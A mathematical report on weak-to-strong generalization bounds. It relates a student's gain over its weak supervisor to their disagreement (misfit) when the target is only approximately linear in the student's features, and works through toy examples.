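# Weak-to-strong guarantees when the target concept is only approximately linear in the student's features

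## What do weak-to-strong guarantees assume about the student's features?

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable machine-learning model, the student, on labels from a less capable one, the weak supervisor. Researchers hope the student will become more accurate than those labels. Interest in the method comes from AI safety, because people may one day have to supervise systems that outperform them, for example by judging whether a million lines of code are safe to run. Their labels will then contain mistakes they cannot find. Researchers imitate this situation by having a small model label data for a large one, and they can check the outcome because they have the true labels.

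Burns, Izmailov and colleagues started this line of work with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, used it to label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels to set a ceiling for comparison. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. On reward modelling, which involves predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

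Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, even though nothing in the training rewards disagreement with the weak labels. Burns and colleagues noted that with infinite data, naively fitting those labels should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, errors included. The theorems in this report avoid that conclusion by limiting what the student can express. They assume that most of the student is frozen and that only a simple function on top is trained. The cleanest of them also assume that the true concept is exactly such a function.

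### Features, heads and errors

The student's features are the vector of internal activations that its neural network computes from an input, usually at the last layer before the output. Weak-to-strong training keeps these features fixed and changes only the weights of a linear head, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, possibly with a constant. This is narrower than the procedure that prompted the theory, in which Burns and colleagues mostly fine-tuned whole networks.

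For each input, the target function f gives the true label, g gives the weak supervisor's label, and s gives the trained student's prediction. The mean squared distance between two functions is their squared difference averaged over the distribution of inputs. The notation ⟨a, b⟩ stands for the average of a·b, and two functions are orthogonal when that average is zero.

The gain G is the supervisor's error minus the student's error, both measured against the target:

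G = average of (g − f)² − average of (s − f)².

G is positive when the student is better than the supervisor. The misfit vector is q = g − s, the part of the weak label that the student failed to reproduce, and the misfit M is the average of q². A developer can compute M from the inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions, but needs true labels to compute G. A theorem relating G to M would therefore let the developer quantify the improvement without true labels.

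### Why fitting a head is a projection

Let V be the set of all functions that heads can express on the student's features. With unlimited weak labels, a student that minimises squared error on them ends at s, the member of V with the smallest mean squared distance to g. Geometrically, s is the projection of g onto V. More data brings the trained head closer to s, but the head can converge to g only if g lies in V.

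A toy case makes this concrete. Let each input have two independent coordinates, x and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half. The student's only feature is x, so its heads have the form cx for some number c. (A constant term would change nothing, because every function in this example averages to zero and the best constant is therefore zero.) Let the supervisor's label be g = ax + bv. Since x² and v² always equal 1 and the product xv averages to zero, the mean squared distance between cx and g is

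(a − c)² + b².

The best choice is c = a, which leaves a squared error of b². The student is then s = ax, and the misfit vector is q = bv. The student has the same coefficient on x as the supervisor, whether or not that coefficient is correct, and has no v component. More labels would not change this, because no value of c adds one.

The remark about perfect imitation applies to a student flexible enough to express g. If v were added to the student's features here, the student would reproduce ax + bv in full.

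### The gain is at least the misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this picture into a theorem. It needs a convex class of heads, which means that any weighted average of two available heads is also an available head. It also needs realizability: some head on the student's features reproduces the target exactly. And the student must be the true minimiser of squared error on the weak labels over the whole input distribution. Under these conditions

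average of (s − f)² ≤ average of (g − f)² − M,

or, more briefly, G ≥ M. Nothing in the theorem restricts the supervisor. Its labels may come from any function at all, with errors as large and as systematic as one likes.

The proof takes a few lines. Start by splitting the supervisor's error at the student's prediction, g − f = q + (s − f). Squaring and averaging gives

average of (g − f)² = M + average of (s − f)² + 2⟨q, s − f⟩,

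and moving the student's error to the left-hand side gives

G = M + 2⟨q, s − f⟩.

The algebra so far holds for any three functions. The theorem follows if the cross term ⟨q, s − f⟩ cannot be negative.

To show that, walk a small step from the student towards the target. For t between 0 and 1 let h = s + t(f − s). Realizability puts f in V, the student s is in V by construction, and convexity then puts every point between them in V as well. So h is a function that some head can express. The student is the closest point of V to g, and h therefore cannot be closer. Since g − h = q + t(s − f), this means

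M + 2t⟨q, s − f⟩ + t² · average of (s − f)² ≥ M.

After we cancel M and divide by 2t, the last term vanishes as t shrinks to zero. This leaves ⟨q, s − f⟩ ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

This is the Pythagorean inequality for projections onto convex sets. In the triangle with corners g, s and f, the angle at s is at least a right angle, so the squared distance from g to f is at least the sum of the squared distances from g to s and from s to f.

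With unrestricted linear heads, the angle is exactly 90 degrees. V is then a linear space, so a step from s directly away from f also stays in V, and t may be negative. Dividing by a negative t reverses the inequality and gives ⟨q, s − f⟩ ≤ 0. Both inequalities can hold only if the cross term is zero, and then G = M. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) restates this result, describing the gain as the mean square of the part of the supervisor's error outside the student's linear space.

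In the toy case, let the target be f = x and the supervisor be g = 1.3x + 0.5v. The supervisor overweights x by 0.3 and adds a spurious dependence on v.

| Quantity | Function | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 0.3x + 0.5v | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 |
| Student's error (student is 1.3x) | 0.3x | 0.09 |
| Misfit | 0.5v | 0.25 |
| Gain | | 0.34 − 0.09 = 0.25 |

The gain and the misfit are both 0.25. The student removed the error in v, which it could not express, and kept the error in x, which it could. The misfit gives the size of the improvement without any true labels, but it doesn't measure the student's remaining error of 0.09. The theorem is only about improvement over the supervisor, so a student can improve and still have a large error. If the supervisor had been 3x + 0.5v, the misfit and the gain would still be 0.25, but the student's error would be 4.

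Someone who knows the supervisor's error, perhaps because true labels were available when the supervisor was trained, can subtract the misfit from it. In the example, this gives the student's error, 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. Charikar and colleagues proposed using this difference to choose among several weak supervisors, deploying the student for which it is smallest.

If the class of heads is convex but not linear, the gain can exceed the misfit. For example, suppose c must lie between 0 and 1, the supervisor is the same as before, and the target is 0.5x. The student then ends at the upper limit, s = x. The misfit is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, the supervisor's error is 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89, and the student's error is 0.25. The gain is 0.64, nearly twice the misfit, because the limit on c happens to move the student closer to the target.

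Training often includes a penalty on the weights, which can make the gain differ from the misfit even when the concept is exactly linear in the student's features. Li and Cai show that the cross term vanishes for every target and every supervisor error only when training acts as an orthogonal projection. A ridge fit does not, because its penalty shrinks the fitted coefficient. Suppose the penalty multiplies the coefficient by 0.8, the target is x, and the supervisor is 0.7x + 0.5v. The student becomes 0.56x, with an error of about 0.19 against the supervisor's 0.34. The gain is about 0.15 while the misfit is 0.27, so the misfit overstates the improvement, even though an unpenalised head could express the target perfectly. With the earlier supervisor, 1.3x + 0.5v, the same shrinkage moves the student closer to the target, and the gain of 0.338 slightly exceeds the misfit of 0.318.

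### Rich enough for the target, too poor for the errors

Realizability is a condition on the student's features, with a plausible motivation. Charikar and colleagues suggest that strong and weak models differ mainly in the quality of the representations they acquired in pretraining. They compare the strong model to a person who speaks several languages and is learning Italian. Much of that task is combining things the person already knows from Spanish and French, whereas someone who speaks only English has less to combine. On this view, a fine-tuning task is a simple function of good features, and a linear head is a reasonable model of it.

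However, the theorem does not guarantee any gain if the features are rich enough to express the weak labels too. The student then reproduces g, the misfit is zero, and, because the class is linear, the gain is also zero. A useful guarantee therefore needs features that can express the target but not all of the supervisor's error. In the toy case, the features must include x but not v.

Advanced models may not stay in this favourable position. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, which fits the idea that one model's errors are hard to express in another model's features. But they also warn that future models, having trained on a great deal of human text, will probably represent human judgements well, including mistaken ones. A head on such features could copy a human supervisor's errors quite well. The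 theorem would still be true, but the misfit would be small, and so would the guaranteed gain.

Under realizability, the kind of disagreement does not matter because the target lies in V, so projection discards nothing true. As Charikar and colleagues put it, projection then moves the labels only towards the true function, and any misfit is "in the correct direction". Without realizability, a student that departs from its supervisor's labels might be correcting an error or discarding something true, and we cannot tell which from the misfit alone.

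### The extension to cross-entropy

Most of the tasks that Burns and colleagues studied ask for a classification, where models output probabilities and training usually minimises cross-entropy instead of squared error. For a true probability p and a predicted probability u, the cross-entropy is −p log u − (1 − p) log(1 − u). It equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖u) = p log(p/u) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − u)),

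plus a term that depends only on p and that no model can change. Comparing two models by cross-entropy therefore comes to the same thing as comparing them by KL divergence from the target.

KL divergence, like squared distance, is a Bregman divergence, although it is not symmetric and so is not a distance. Each Bregman divergence comes from a strictly convex function and measures how far that function rises above its tangent line. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, observed that the Pythagorean inequality holds for all Bregman divergences, provided that the set is convex and the projection minimises over the first argument of the divergence. For a convex class of heads that contains the target, they conclude that the student's cross-entropy is lower than the supervisor's by at least the average of KL(s‖g), which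 serves as the misfit.

The theorem covers a student that minimises KL(s‖g), with the student as the first argument, but standard training on weak labels minimises KL(g‖s), with the supervisor first.

Suppose, for example, that the features carry no information, so a head can output only one constant probability. The true probability is 0.8 for every input, and the supervisor predicts 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the other half. The supervisor's average KL divergence from the target is 0.0680 nats.

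| Training objective | Student's output | Student's divergence from target | Gain | Misfit under the same objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, KL(s‖g) | 0.786 | 0.0006 | 0.0674 | 0.0674 |
| Standard, KL(g‖s) | 0.750 | 0.0070 | 0.0610 | 0.0633 |

The reversed objective averages the supervisor's log-odds, while the standard objective averages its probabilities. Both students improve on the supervisor. But under the standard objective the misfit is larger than the gain, so treating the misfit as a guaranteed improvement would slightly overstate the gain in this case.

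The convexity assumption is harder to satisfy for classification than for regression. A logistic head passes a linear function of the features through an S-shaped curve, and the average of two logistic heads is generally not a logistic head. For example, suppose there is one real-valued feature z, and we average a head that always outputs 0.5 with a head that rises steeply from 0 to 1. The average levels off at 0.25 and 0.75, whereas any logistic head that varies with z approaches 0 at one end and 1 at the other.

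Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by training a mixture, a weighted average of k logistic heads, under the reversed objective. If the mixture comes close enough to the best one available, the student's cross-entropy satisfies

student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − average of KL(s‖g) + O(1/√k).

The last term is an error that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of k, so halving this bound takes four times as many heads. With c classes instead of two, the term becomes O(√(c/k)). The argument uses random sampling. Any function in the convex hull of the heads is an average over some collection of them, possibly a very large one, and k heads drawn at random from that collection have an average close to that function. This requires that the heads not be too confident. Specifically, the largest reciprocal of the probabilities that the heads assign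 at each input must have a finite average over inputs. A penalty on the weights can enforce this.

The theorem bounds loss but not accuracy, which is what most experiments report. The reversed objective is not convex in the weights of the heads, so training may stop short of the near-optimal mixture that the theorem requires. The theorem also does not give the constant needed to calculate the size of the error term at k = 100, the value Mulgund and Pabbaraju used in their main experiments.

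These guarantees all still assume realizability, meaning that a single head in the class gives the true probability at every input. For logistic heads, this requires the log-odds of the true probability to be a linear function of the features. Mulgund and Pabbaraju report that this did not hold in their experiments on real data. A later paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), removes both the convexity and realizability assumptions by averaging over the randomness of training as well as over inputs, and has an explicit error term in their place.

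### The residual

There is direct evidence that exact linearity is too strong an assumption for language models. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers with true labels on the frozen final activations of their strong models, and got 72% accuracy on average over a subset of their language tasks. Fine-tuning the same models on true labels gave 82%. They concluded that the final activations do not represent most of these tasks completely linearly.

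The squared-loss setting has a simple way to describe the shortfall. Let Pf be the projection of the target onto V, that is, the head that unlimited true labels would produce. The residual is what remains:

r = f − Pf.

Realizability means that r = 0, and its failure is usually called misspecification. The residual size ε is the average of r², which is also the error of the best possible linear head. Charikar and colleagues also write it as ε. Li and Cai write it as A and describe it as the floor on the student's risk, even with clean labels.

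With linear heads, the residual f − Pf is orthogonal to every function in V. If it were not, adding a small multiple of some function in V to Pf would bring it closer to f, but Pf is already the closest function in V.

The residual depends on the features and the distribution of inputs as much as on the concept. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the target be their product. Neither feature is correlated with the product, so the best linear head outputs zero everywhere, the residual is the entire target, and ε = 1. If the student also has the product as a third feature, ε drops to 0. With only the original two features, ε is also 0 if every input has x₂ = 1, because the product then equals x₁. A large residual therefore shows that a linear function of these activations cannot express the concept on these inputs, but the student may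 still have the information to work it out.

The proof of the misfit–gain theorem uses realizability only in the step from the student towards the target. When r is not zero, the target lies outside V, and the intermediate function h generally does too. The student is still the closest point of V to the weak labels, but this no longer constrains h, so the sign of the cross term is undetermined. In the toy case, a target of x + 0.2v has residual 0.2v and residual size 0.04.

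## How does the guarantee change when the concept is only nearly linear?

For a target outside V, Charikar and colleagues prove a second theorem, which keeps the form of the first and adds error terms. It relaxes two assumptions together. The best head may now miss the target by a mean squared distance ε, and the student trains on n weakly labelled inputs instead of an unlimited supply. The class of heads must still be convex, and the target, the weak labels and the heads must all stay within fixed bounds. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the n inputs,

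student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4)).

Here C is a constant that reflects the complexity of the class of heads, and O(√ε) is a term of at most a constant times √ε when ε is small. The last two terms come from the limited number of weak labels and vanish as n grows. The O(√ε) term comes from the residual, and more weakly labelled data does not remove it.

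Since ε is the average of r², √ε is the root-mean-square size of the residual, in the same units as the labels. If the residual typically shifts a label by 0.1, then ε is 0.01, and the theorem subtracts a term proportional to 0.1. A residual that looks negligible as a mean squared error can therefore noticeably weaken the guarantee.

For cross-entropy, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a corresponding guarantee for the reversed KL objective, with the same O(√ε) term and its own finite-sample terms.

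### Where the square root comes from

The O in the theorem hides the constant, so a developer can't tell from the statement whether the error from a residual of 0.01 would cancel all of a misfit of 0.25. The proof in Charikar and colleagues' appendix contains an explicit version of the bound.

Write d(a, b) for the mean squared distance between a and b, and suppose for now that weak labels are unlimited. The proof begins by swapping the target f for the best head Pf. Since Pf lies in V, the realizable theorem applies to it:

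d(g, Pf) ≥ d(s, Pf) + M.

This inequality compares both models with Pf, and the theorem needs a comparison with f. The triangle inequality makes the conversion. Root-mean-square distances obey it just as ordinary distances do, so the student's distance from f is at most its distance from Pf plus √ε, and the supervisor's distance from Pf is at most its distance from f plus √ε. Squaring these two statements gives

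student's error ≤ d(s, Pf) + ε + 2√(ε · d(s, Pf)),

d(g, Pf) ≤ supervisor's error + ε + 2√(ε · supervisor's error).

Putting the three inequalities together, we get

G ≥ M − [2ε + 2√(ε · supervisor's error) + 2√(ε · d(s, Pf))].

The bracketed term is the slack, the amount by which the gain might fall short of the misfit. Because all the functions stay within fixed bounds, the supervisor's error and d(s, Pf) are at most a constant, so the bracketed term is O(√ε).

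The triangle inequality is where the argument loses information, because it allows for the worst possible direction. The exact expansions are

student's error = d(s, Pf) + ε − 2⟨s − Pf, r⟩,

d(g, Pf) = supervisor's error + ε + 2⟨g − f, r⟩.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to replace each inner product with its worst-case value. The inequality bounds |⟨a, b⟩| by the square root of the product of the averages of a² and b². For linear heads, this replacement is unnecessary in the first line. Since s − Pf is in V and r is orthogonal to V, the inner product is zero and the student's error is exactly d(s, Pf) + ε. In the second line, the replacement is exact only if the supervisor's error is a positive multiple of the residual.

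The fourth roots in the theorem have a similar origin. By uniform convergence, a standard argument from learning theory, every head's squared error on the sample is within roughly 1/√n of its squared error over all inputs. The student that fits the sample best therefore has a misfit at most about 1/√n above the minimum, and by the Pythagorean inequality its squared distance from the ideal student s is at most that excess. Another triangle inequality extends the bound from s to the student actually trained, and it uses the square root of this squared distance, which is where the fourth root comes from. Halving these terms requires sixteen times as many weak labels. For heads trained with a ridge penalty, Li and Cai bound the root-mean-square distance between the fitted student and its unlimited-data limit by a term of order 1/√n, so four times as many labels halve that term.

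### The exact gain for linear heads

With linear heads and unlimited weak labels, there is no need for an inequality at all. Substituting f = Pf + r into the earlier identity G = M + 2⟨q, s − f⟩ gives

G = M + 2⟨q, s − Pf⟩ − 2⟨q, r⟩.

As in the realizable case, q is orthogonal to every function in V, so the middle term disappears, and

G = M − 2⟨q, r⟩.

The residual thus changes the guarantee only through the alignment term ⟨q, r⟩, which is the average product of the part of the weak labels that the student dropped and the part of the target that no head can express. The gain is smaller than the misfit when these two parts tend to have the same sign on the same inputs, and larger when they tend to have opposite signs.

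Li and Cai's Theorem 5.1 includes this identity, with ⟨f, q⟩ in place of ⟨q, r⟩. The two are equal because q is orthogonal to Pf. They use the identity to separate M, which a developer can compute without true labels, from what depends on the unknown target.

A second form of the same identity says more about why a student improves. Split the supervisor's error g − f into a part inside V, which some head can express, and a part u that is orthogonal to V. The student copies the part inside V and drops u, but it also lacks the residual. Therefore

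supervisor's error = (mean square of the part inside V) + (mean square of u),

student's error = (mean square of the part inside V) + ε,

G = (mean square of u) − ε.

This is the single-supervisor case of Li and Cai's Proposition 4.1, which also covers weighted mixtures of several supervisors. The student can't express anything outside V, so it removes the supervisor's error there but also misses the part of the target there. It gains exactly when the error it removes is larger than the part of the target it misses.

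The two forms agree because q = u + r. The misfit vector is the sum of the errors the student dropped and the part of the truth it dropped with them, and M is the mean square of that vector.

Equally accurate supervisors can also produce different gains. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the residual size is 2 and the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5, of which 4 lies along one direction and 1 along another. The students' average error is 3 if the larger part is outside V, but 6 if it is inside, which is worse than the supervisors' error. More generally, when the spaces inside and outside V are large enough, a supervisor with error F can produce any gain from −ε to F − ε, depending only on how its error divides between them.

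### A small residual in numbers

In the earlier toy case, the student's only feature is x. If the target is f = x + 0.1v, the best linear head is x, the residual is 0.1v, and ε is 0.01. That head captures about 99% of the target's mean square.

Let the supervisor be g = 1.3x + 0.5v, which overstates x a little and v a great deal. The student is again 1.3x, so the misfit vector is 0.5v and the misfit is 0.25. The supervisor's error is 0.3x + 0.4v, with mean square 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The student's error is 0.3x − 0.1v, with mean square 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The gain is 0.15, but using the misfit to estimate it would give 0.25.

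Both exact formulas give the right answer. The alignment term is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so G = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The supervisor's error outside V is 0.4v, so G = 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15.

The slack from the 2024 proof is

2(0.01) + 2√(0.01 × 0.25) + 2√(0.01 × 0.09) = 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.18,

which guarantees a gain of only 0.07. The actual shortfall is 0.10, and we can trace the other 0.08 to the two triangle inequalities. The bound on the student's error allows for 0.16 where the truth is 0.10. The bound on d(g, Pf) allows for 0.36 where the truth is 0.34.

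Now reverse the sign of v in the supervisor's labels and leave everything else unchanged.

| Quantity | g = 1.3x + 0.5v | g = 1.3x − 0.5v |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit M | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alignment term ⟨q, r⟩ | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Supervisor's error | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Student's error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gain | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Slack in the 2024 proof | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Gain that the 2024 proof guarantees | 0.07 | 0.04 |

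The student is the same function in both columns because neither version of v affects it. The supervisor in the second column is worse, so the student improves on it by more. The misfit is also the same in both columns, and its value is midway between the two gains.

This affects the rule for choosing among weak supervisors by their error minus the misfit. With a residual,

student's error = supervisor's error − M + 2⟨q, r⟩.

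Without the last term, the rule predicts an error of 0 for the student in the first column and 0.20 for the student in the second. It would rank the first supervisor higher, although the two students are identical.

### What a large alignment term requires

Since s lies in V and r is orthogonal to V, the alignment term ⟨q, r⟩ equals ⟨g, r⟩. This term depends on the supervisor, the target and the student's features, but not on where in V the student ends up, so more weak labels don't change it.

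This also gives the term a concrete meaning: it measures how strongly the supervisor's labels reproduce the nonlinear part of the target. Suppose that g contains β times the residual, plus other components that are either inside V or orthogonal to r. Then ⟨q, r⟩ = βε, and

G = M − 2βε.

When β = 0, the supervisor's labels contain no part of the residual, so the residual is orthogonal to the misfit vector and the gain equals the misfit M exactly. For example, let w be a third independent coordinate, let the target be x + 0.1w, and let the supervisor be 1.3x + 0.5v. The supervisor's error is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.35 and the student's is 0.10, so the gain is 0.25, which equals the misfit. The residual adds 0.01 to both errors, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

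When β = 1, the supervisor captures the nonlinear part exactly, the student discards it, and the gain is M − 2ε. More generally, if the supervisor captures some of the nonlinear part without exaggerating it, β is between 0 and 1 and the shortfall is at most 2ε. In the running example, 2ε is 0.02, far less than the actual shortfall of 0.10.

In the running example, β = 5, because the supervisor gives v a weight of 0.5 where the truth is 0.1. This is the largest value possible at that misfit, since β is at most √(M/ε). A shortfall proportional to √ε therefore requires a supervisor that detects the nonlinear part of the target and overstates it by a factor that grows without limit as ε shrinks with M fixed. Such a supervisor seems rather special but not absurd. A supervisor whose mistakes are unrelated to the nonlinear part doesn't behave this way, but someone who relies heavily on a slightly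 relevant cue does, if the student's features omit that cue.

### A sharper bound, and when a gain is certain

A developer who does not know the alignment term can still limit it. By Cauchy–Schwarz, ⟨q, r⟩ is at most √(Mε), so for linear heads

G ≥ M − 2√(Mε).

The same bound holds for any convex class, where r is again the target minus the best head. If we move from the student towards Pf instead of towards the target, we stay inside V, so ⟨q, s − Pf⟩ ≥ 0. Substituting this into the expression for G above gives G ≥ M − 2⟨q, r⟩, and the bound then follows from Cauchy–Schwarz.

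When the class limits the weights, even a concept that is exactly linear in the features can leave a residual. Suppose heads have the form cx with c between 0 and 1, and the target is 1.2x. The best head is x and the residual is 0.2x, so ε = 0.04. If the supervisor is 1.3x + 0.5v, the student is x, the misfit is 0.34, and the gain is 0.26 − 0.04 = 0.22. The bound guarantees a gain of about 0.11.

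This bound is never weaker than the explicit one in the 2024 proof. The student is the closest head to g, so it is at least as close to g as Pf is, and Pf's distance from g is at most the root of the supervisor's error plus √ε. Multiplying by 2√ε shows that 2√(Mε) is at most 2ε + 2√(ε · supervisor's error), which are the first two terms of the older slack, so the third term is unnecessary. In the running example, the new bound gives 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, which is exactly the gain. The new bound also requires true labels only for ε, whereas the older slack requires them for the supervisor's error and the student's distance from the best head as well.

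The right-hand side is positive when √M is greater than 2√ε, that is, when

ε < M/4.

Below this threshold, the student is certain to be better than its supervisor, whatever errors the supervisor makes. Equivalently, the root-mean-square disagreement between student and supervisor must be more than twice the root-mean-square residual. With a misfit of 0.25, the guarantee holds for any residual smaller than 0.0625.

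M and ε alone do not give a better threshold. Li and Cai show that, for a linear class, a residual of size at most ε is compatible with every gain from M − 2√(Mε) to M + 2√(Mε), inclusive. A residual that is a positive multiple of q gives the lower endpoint, and its negative gives the upper one. Once ε reaches M/4, a developer who knows only M and ε cannot rule out a gain of zero or less.

The guarantee falls off steeply at first, because of the square root.

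| Residual size as a share of the misfit | Guaranteed gain as a share of the misfit |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 4% | 60% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 25% | 0% |

When the residual is one hundredth the size of the misfit, a fifth of the promised gain is no longer guaranteed. Whether a concept is linear enough therefore depends on the residual's size relative to the misfit, not on how well a linear head does in absolute terms. For example, if the target has mean square 1 and the best linear head captures 99% of it, the residual is 0.01. That is comfortably small when the misfit is 0.25. But if the student follows its supervisor closely and the misfit is only 0.03, the threshold is 0.0075, so the residual is too large to guarantee any gain.

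Adding features can only lower the residual, but it also lets the student fit more of the weak labels, which can only lower the misfit. The ratio between the two may therefore rise or fall, so better features may not help.

### The most a student can lose

The guaranteed gain can also be written as

M − 2√(Mε) = (√M − √ε)² − ε.

A square is never negative, so G ≥ −ε for every convex class and every supervisor, which means the student's error can exceed its supervisor's by at most ε. For linear heads, this also follows from the second exact formula, because the mean square of u is never negative.

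The worst case occurs when the supervisor's error lies entirely inside V. The simplest example is a perfect supervisor, whose labels are the target itself. The student can do no better than the best head, so its error is ε while the supervisor's is zero. The same happens with a supervisor of 1.3x + 0.1v for the target x + 0.1v, where the supervisor's error is 0.09 and the student's is 0.10. The misfit equals ε in both cases, so anyone who took it for the gain would expect the student to be better than the supervisor by ε, when it is worse by ε.

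The shortfall of up to 2√(Mε) and the cap of ε have different baselines. The shortfall compares the gain with the misfit, so it measures how far a developer may overestimate the improvement. The cap limits how much worse the student can be than its supervisor. A small residual can therefore make the misfit a poor estimate of the gain without making the student much worse than the labels it learned from. In the running example, the shortfall was 0.10 although ε was only 0.01.

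A penalty on the weights undoes these results, as it undid the equality of gain and misfit under realizability. Li and Cai's general identity for linear learners is

G = (average of g²) − (average of s²) − 2⟨f, q⟩,

and with a penalty, q is no longer orthogonal to V. The unknown term then involves the whole target and not just its residual, so a small ε does not keep it small. Suppose the target is x, the labels are perfect, and the penalty halves the fitted coefficient, as in an example of theirs. The student is 0.5x, with an error of 0.25. The residual is zero and the misfit is 0.25, so ε is below M/4, and yet the gain is −0.25. Both the threshold and the cap fail.

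The guarantees hold again if ε is defined over a smaller class of heads. A head trained with a penalty is the best fit among heads whose penalty is no larger than its own, and for the usual squared penalty those heads form a convex class. In the example, they are the heads cx with c between −0.5 and 0.5. The best of them has an error of 0.25, so a loss of 0.25 exactly equals the cap.

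## Which other published bounds allow for a nonlinear residual?

The bounds so far treat the supervisor's labels as one fixed function and mostly measure errors in squared loss. Other papers use different losses, model the noise in the supervisor's training, or attribute the supervisor's errors to its small network. Several of them don't assume realizability, but each of these has some limitation as a result.

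A theorem that assumes nothing about the target must also cover the perfect supervisor from the previous section, where the gain is −M. To guarantee a gain, a theorem must therefore restrict the target or the supervisor's errors, or include a term that nobody can compute without true labels.

### Bounds that hold for every target

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound for classification that assumes nothing about the target beyond a limit on extreme probabilities. It does not require a convex class of heads either. If we measure errors by average KL divergence from the target, then

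|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C · √(average of KL(g‖s)).

The quantity inside the root is the misfit under the standard training objective. The constant is C = (√2/γ) log(1/γ), where every model gives every class a probability of at least γ.

The published proof has a gap. It uses a variational formula for KL divergence that requires the same test function for both models, but it defines that function differently for the student and the supervisor. A direct argument still gives the same kind of bound, with a smaller constant. For each input, the two errors differ by the sum over classes of f·log(g/s). Since all the probabilities are at least γ, log g and log s differ by at most |g − s|/γ. No class probability differs by more than the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences), which is at most √(KL(g‖s)/2) by Pinsker's inequality. Averaging over inputs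 gives the bound with C = 1/(γ√2).

The bound is loose even with the smaller constant. In the earlier classification example, the student trained with the standard objective had a misfit of 0.0633 nats, and γ was 0.1. The bound therefore allows the two errors to differ by up to 1.78 nats, but the actual gain was only 0.061 nats.

The residual does not appear in this bound because the bound covers every target, including those for which the student does worse. The bound does imply that a student that reproduces its supervisor's labels very closely can't be much better than the supervisor. Yao and colleagues conclude that minimising disagreement with the weak labels also limits the possible improvement.

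Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, extend the result to a larger family of losses. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the ratio between two probability distributions. (Here f is that convex function, not the target.) The family includes KL divergence in either direction, squared Hellinger distance and total variation distance. For each of these, the change in error from supervisor to student is at most of the order of the square root of their disagreement. With n weakly labelled inputs, the bound has two more terms that shrink like the fourth root of 1/n. They acknowledge that this limitation remains unless one adds assumptions such as convexity or Gaussian data.

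Total variation is a metric, so by the triangle inequality the error changes by at most the disagreement itself, with no square root. But the error could still rise or fall.

The reversed-KL guarantee with an O(√ε) term, mentioned in the previous section, does have a sign. Yao and colleagues get it by keeping the convexity assumption and allowing a KL divergence of ε between the best head and the target. Their finite-sample terms shrink like 1/√n, faster than the fourth roots in the squared-loss theorem. However, their loss is unusual because it rescales each model's outputs to sum to one over all inputs, then compares the resulting distributions. A supervisor that halves every correct output has no error by this measure. The theorem therefore concerns how a model distributes its output across inputs, which is not what cross-entropy measures in ordinary classification.

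### Averaging over training runs

Xu and colleagues average over training runs instead of assuming realizability and convexity, and they still count the misfit as a potential gain. Both the supervisor and the student may vary between runs.

Their proof uses an average of supervisors. Fix a trained student and consider all the supervisors that could have led to it, weighted by their probability. Let ḡ be the average of their labels. For squared loss, the central equation in the proof becomes

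G = M + 2⟨ḡ − s, s − f⟩,

where every term is now also an average over training runs. This is the earlier identity for G, with the misfit vector averaged over the supervisors compatible with each student. Without realizability the inner product may be negative, so Xu and colleagues limit its size with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

G ≥ M − 2√(student's error × D),

where D is the mean squared distance between s and ḡ.

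The student's own error appears on the right, which makes the bound hard to interpret. It becomes clearer once we separate out the variance of the supervisors' labels around ḡ. The misfit is D plus this variance, and the supervisor's error is the error of ḡ plus the same variance. Substituting both and solving for the student's error gives

√(student's error) ≤ √D + √(error of ḡ).

This is the triangle inequality. Averaging removes the errors that vary from run to run, so ḡ is at least as accurate as a typical supervisor, and a student close to ḡ shares that advantage. If there is only one possible supervisor, ḡ equals g and there is no variance to remove, so we can't use the inequality to determine whether the student improves.

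Dropping the realizability assumption does not remove the residual. In the running example, the target is x + 0.1v and the student's only feature is x. Suppose the supervisor is 1.3x + bv, with b equal to 0.6 in half of the training runs and −0.4 in the other half. The student is 1.3x in every run, so it carries no information about b, and ḡ is 1.3x + 0.1v.

| Quantity | b is 0.6 or −0.4 | b is always 0.5 |
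|---|---|---|
| Misfit M | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Distance D between s and ḡ | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Supervisor's error | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Student's error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gain | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Guaranteed gain | 0.20 | −0.07 |

In the first column, the supervisors are right about v on average, and D equals the residual size, 0.01. In the second, every supervisor overstates v in the same way, and D is as large as the misfit. The requirement now applies to ḡ instead of the target, so the guarantee is useful only if the student's head can nearly express what the supervisors have in common. If they share the nonlinear part of the concept, D includes it.

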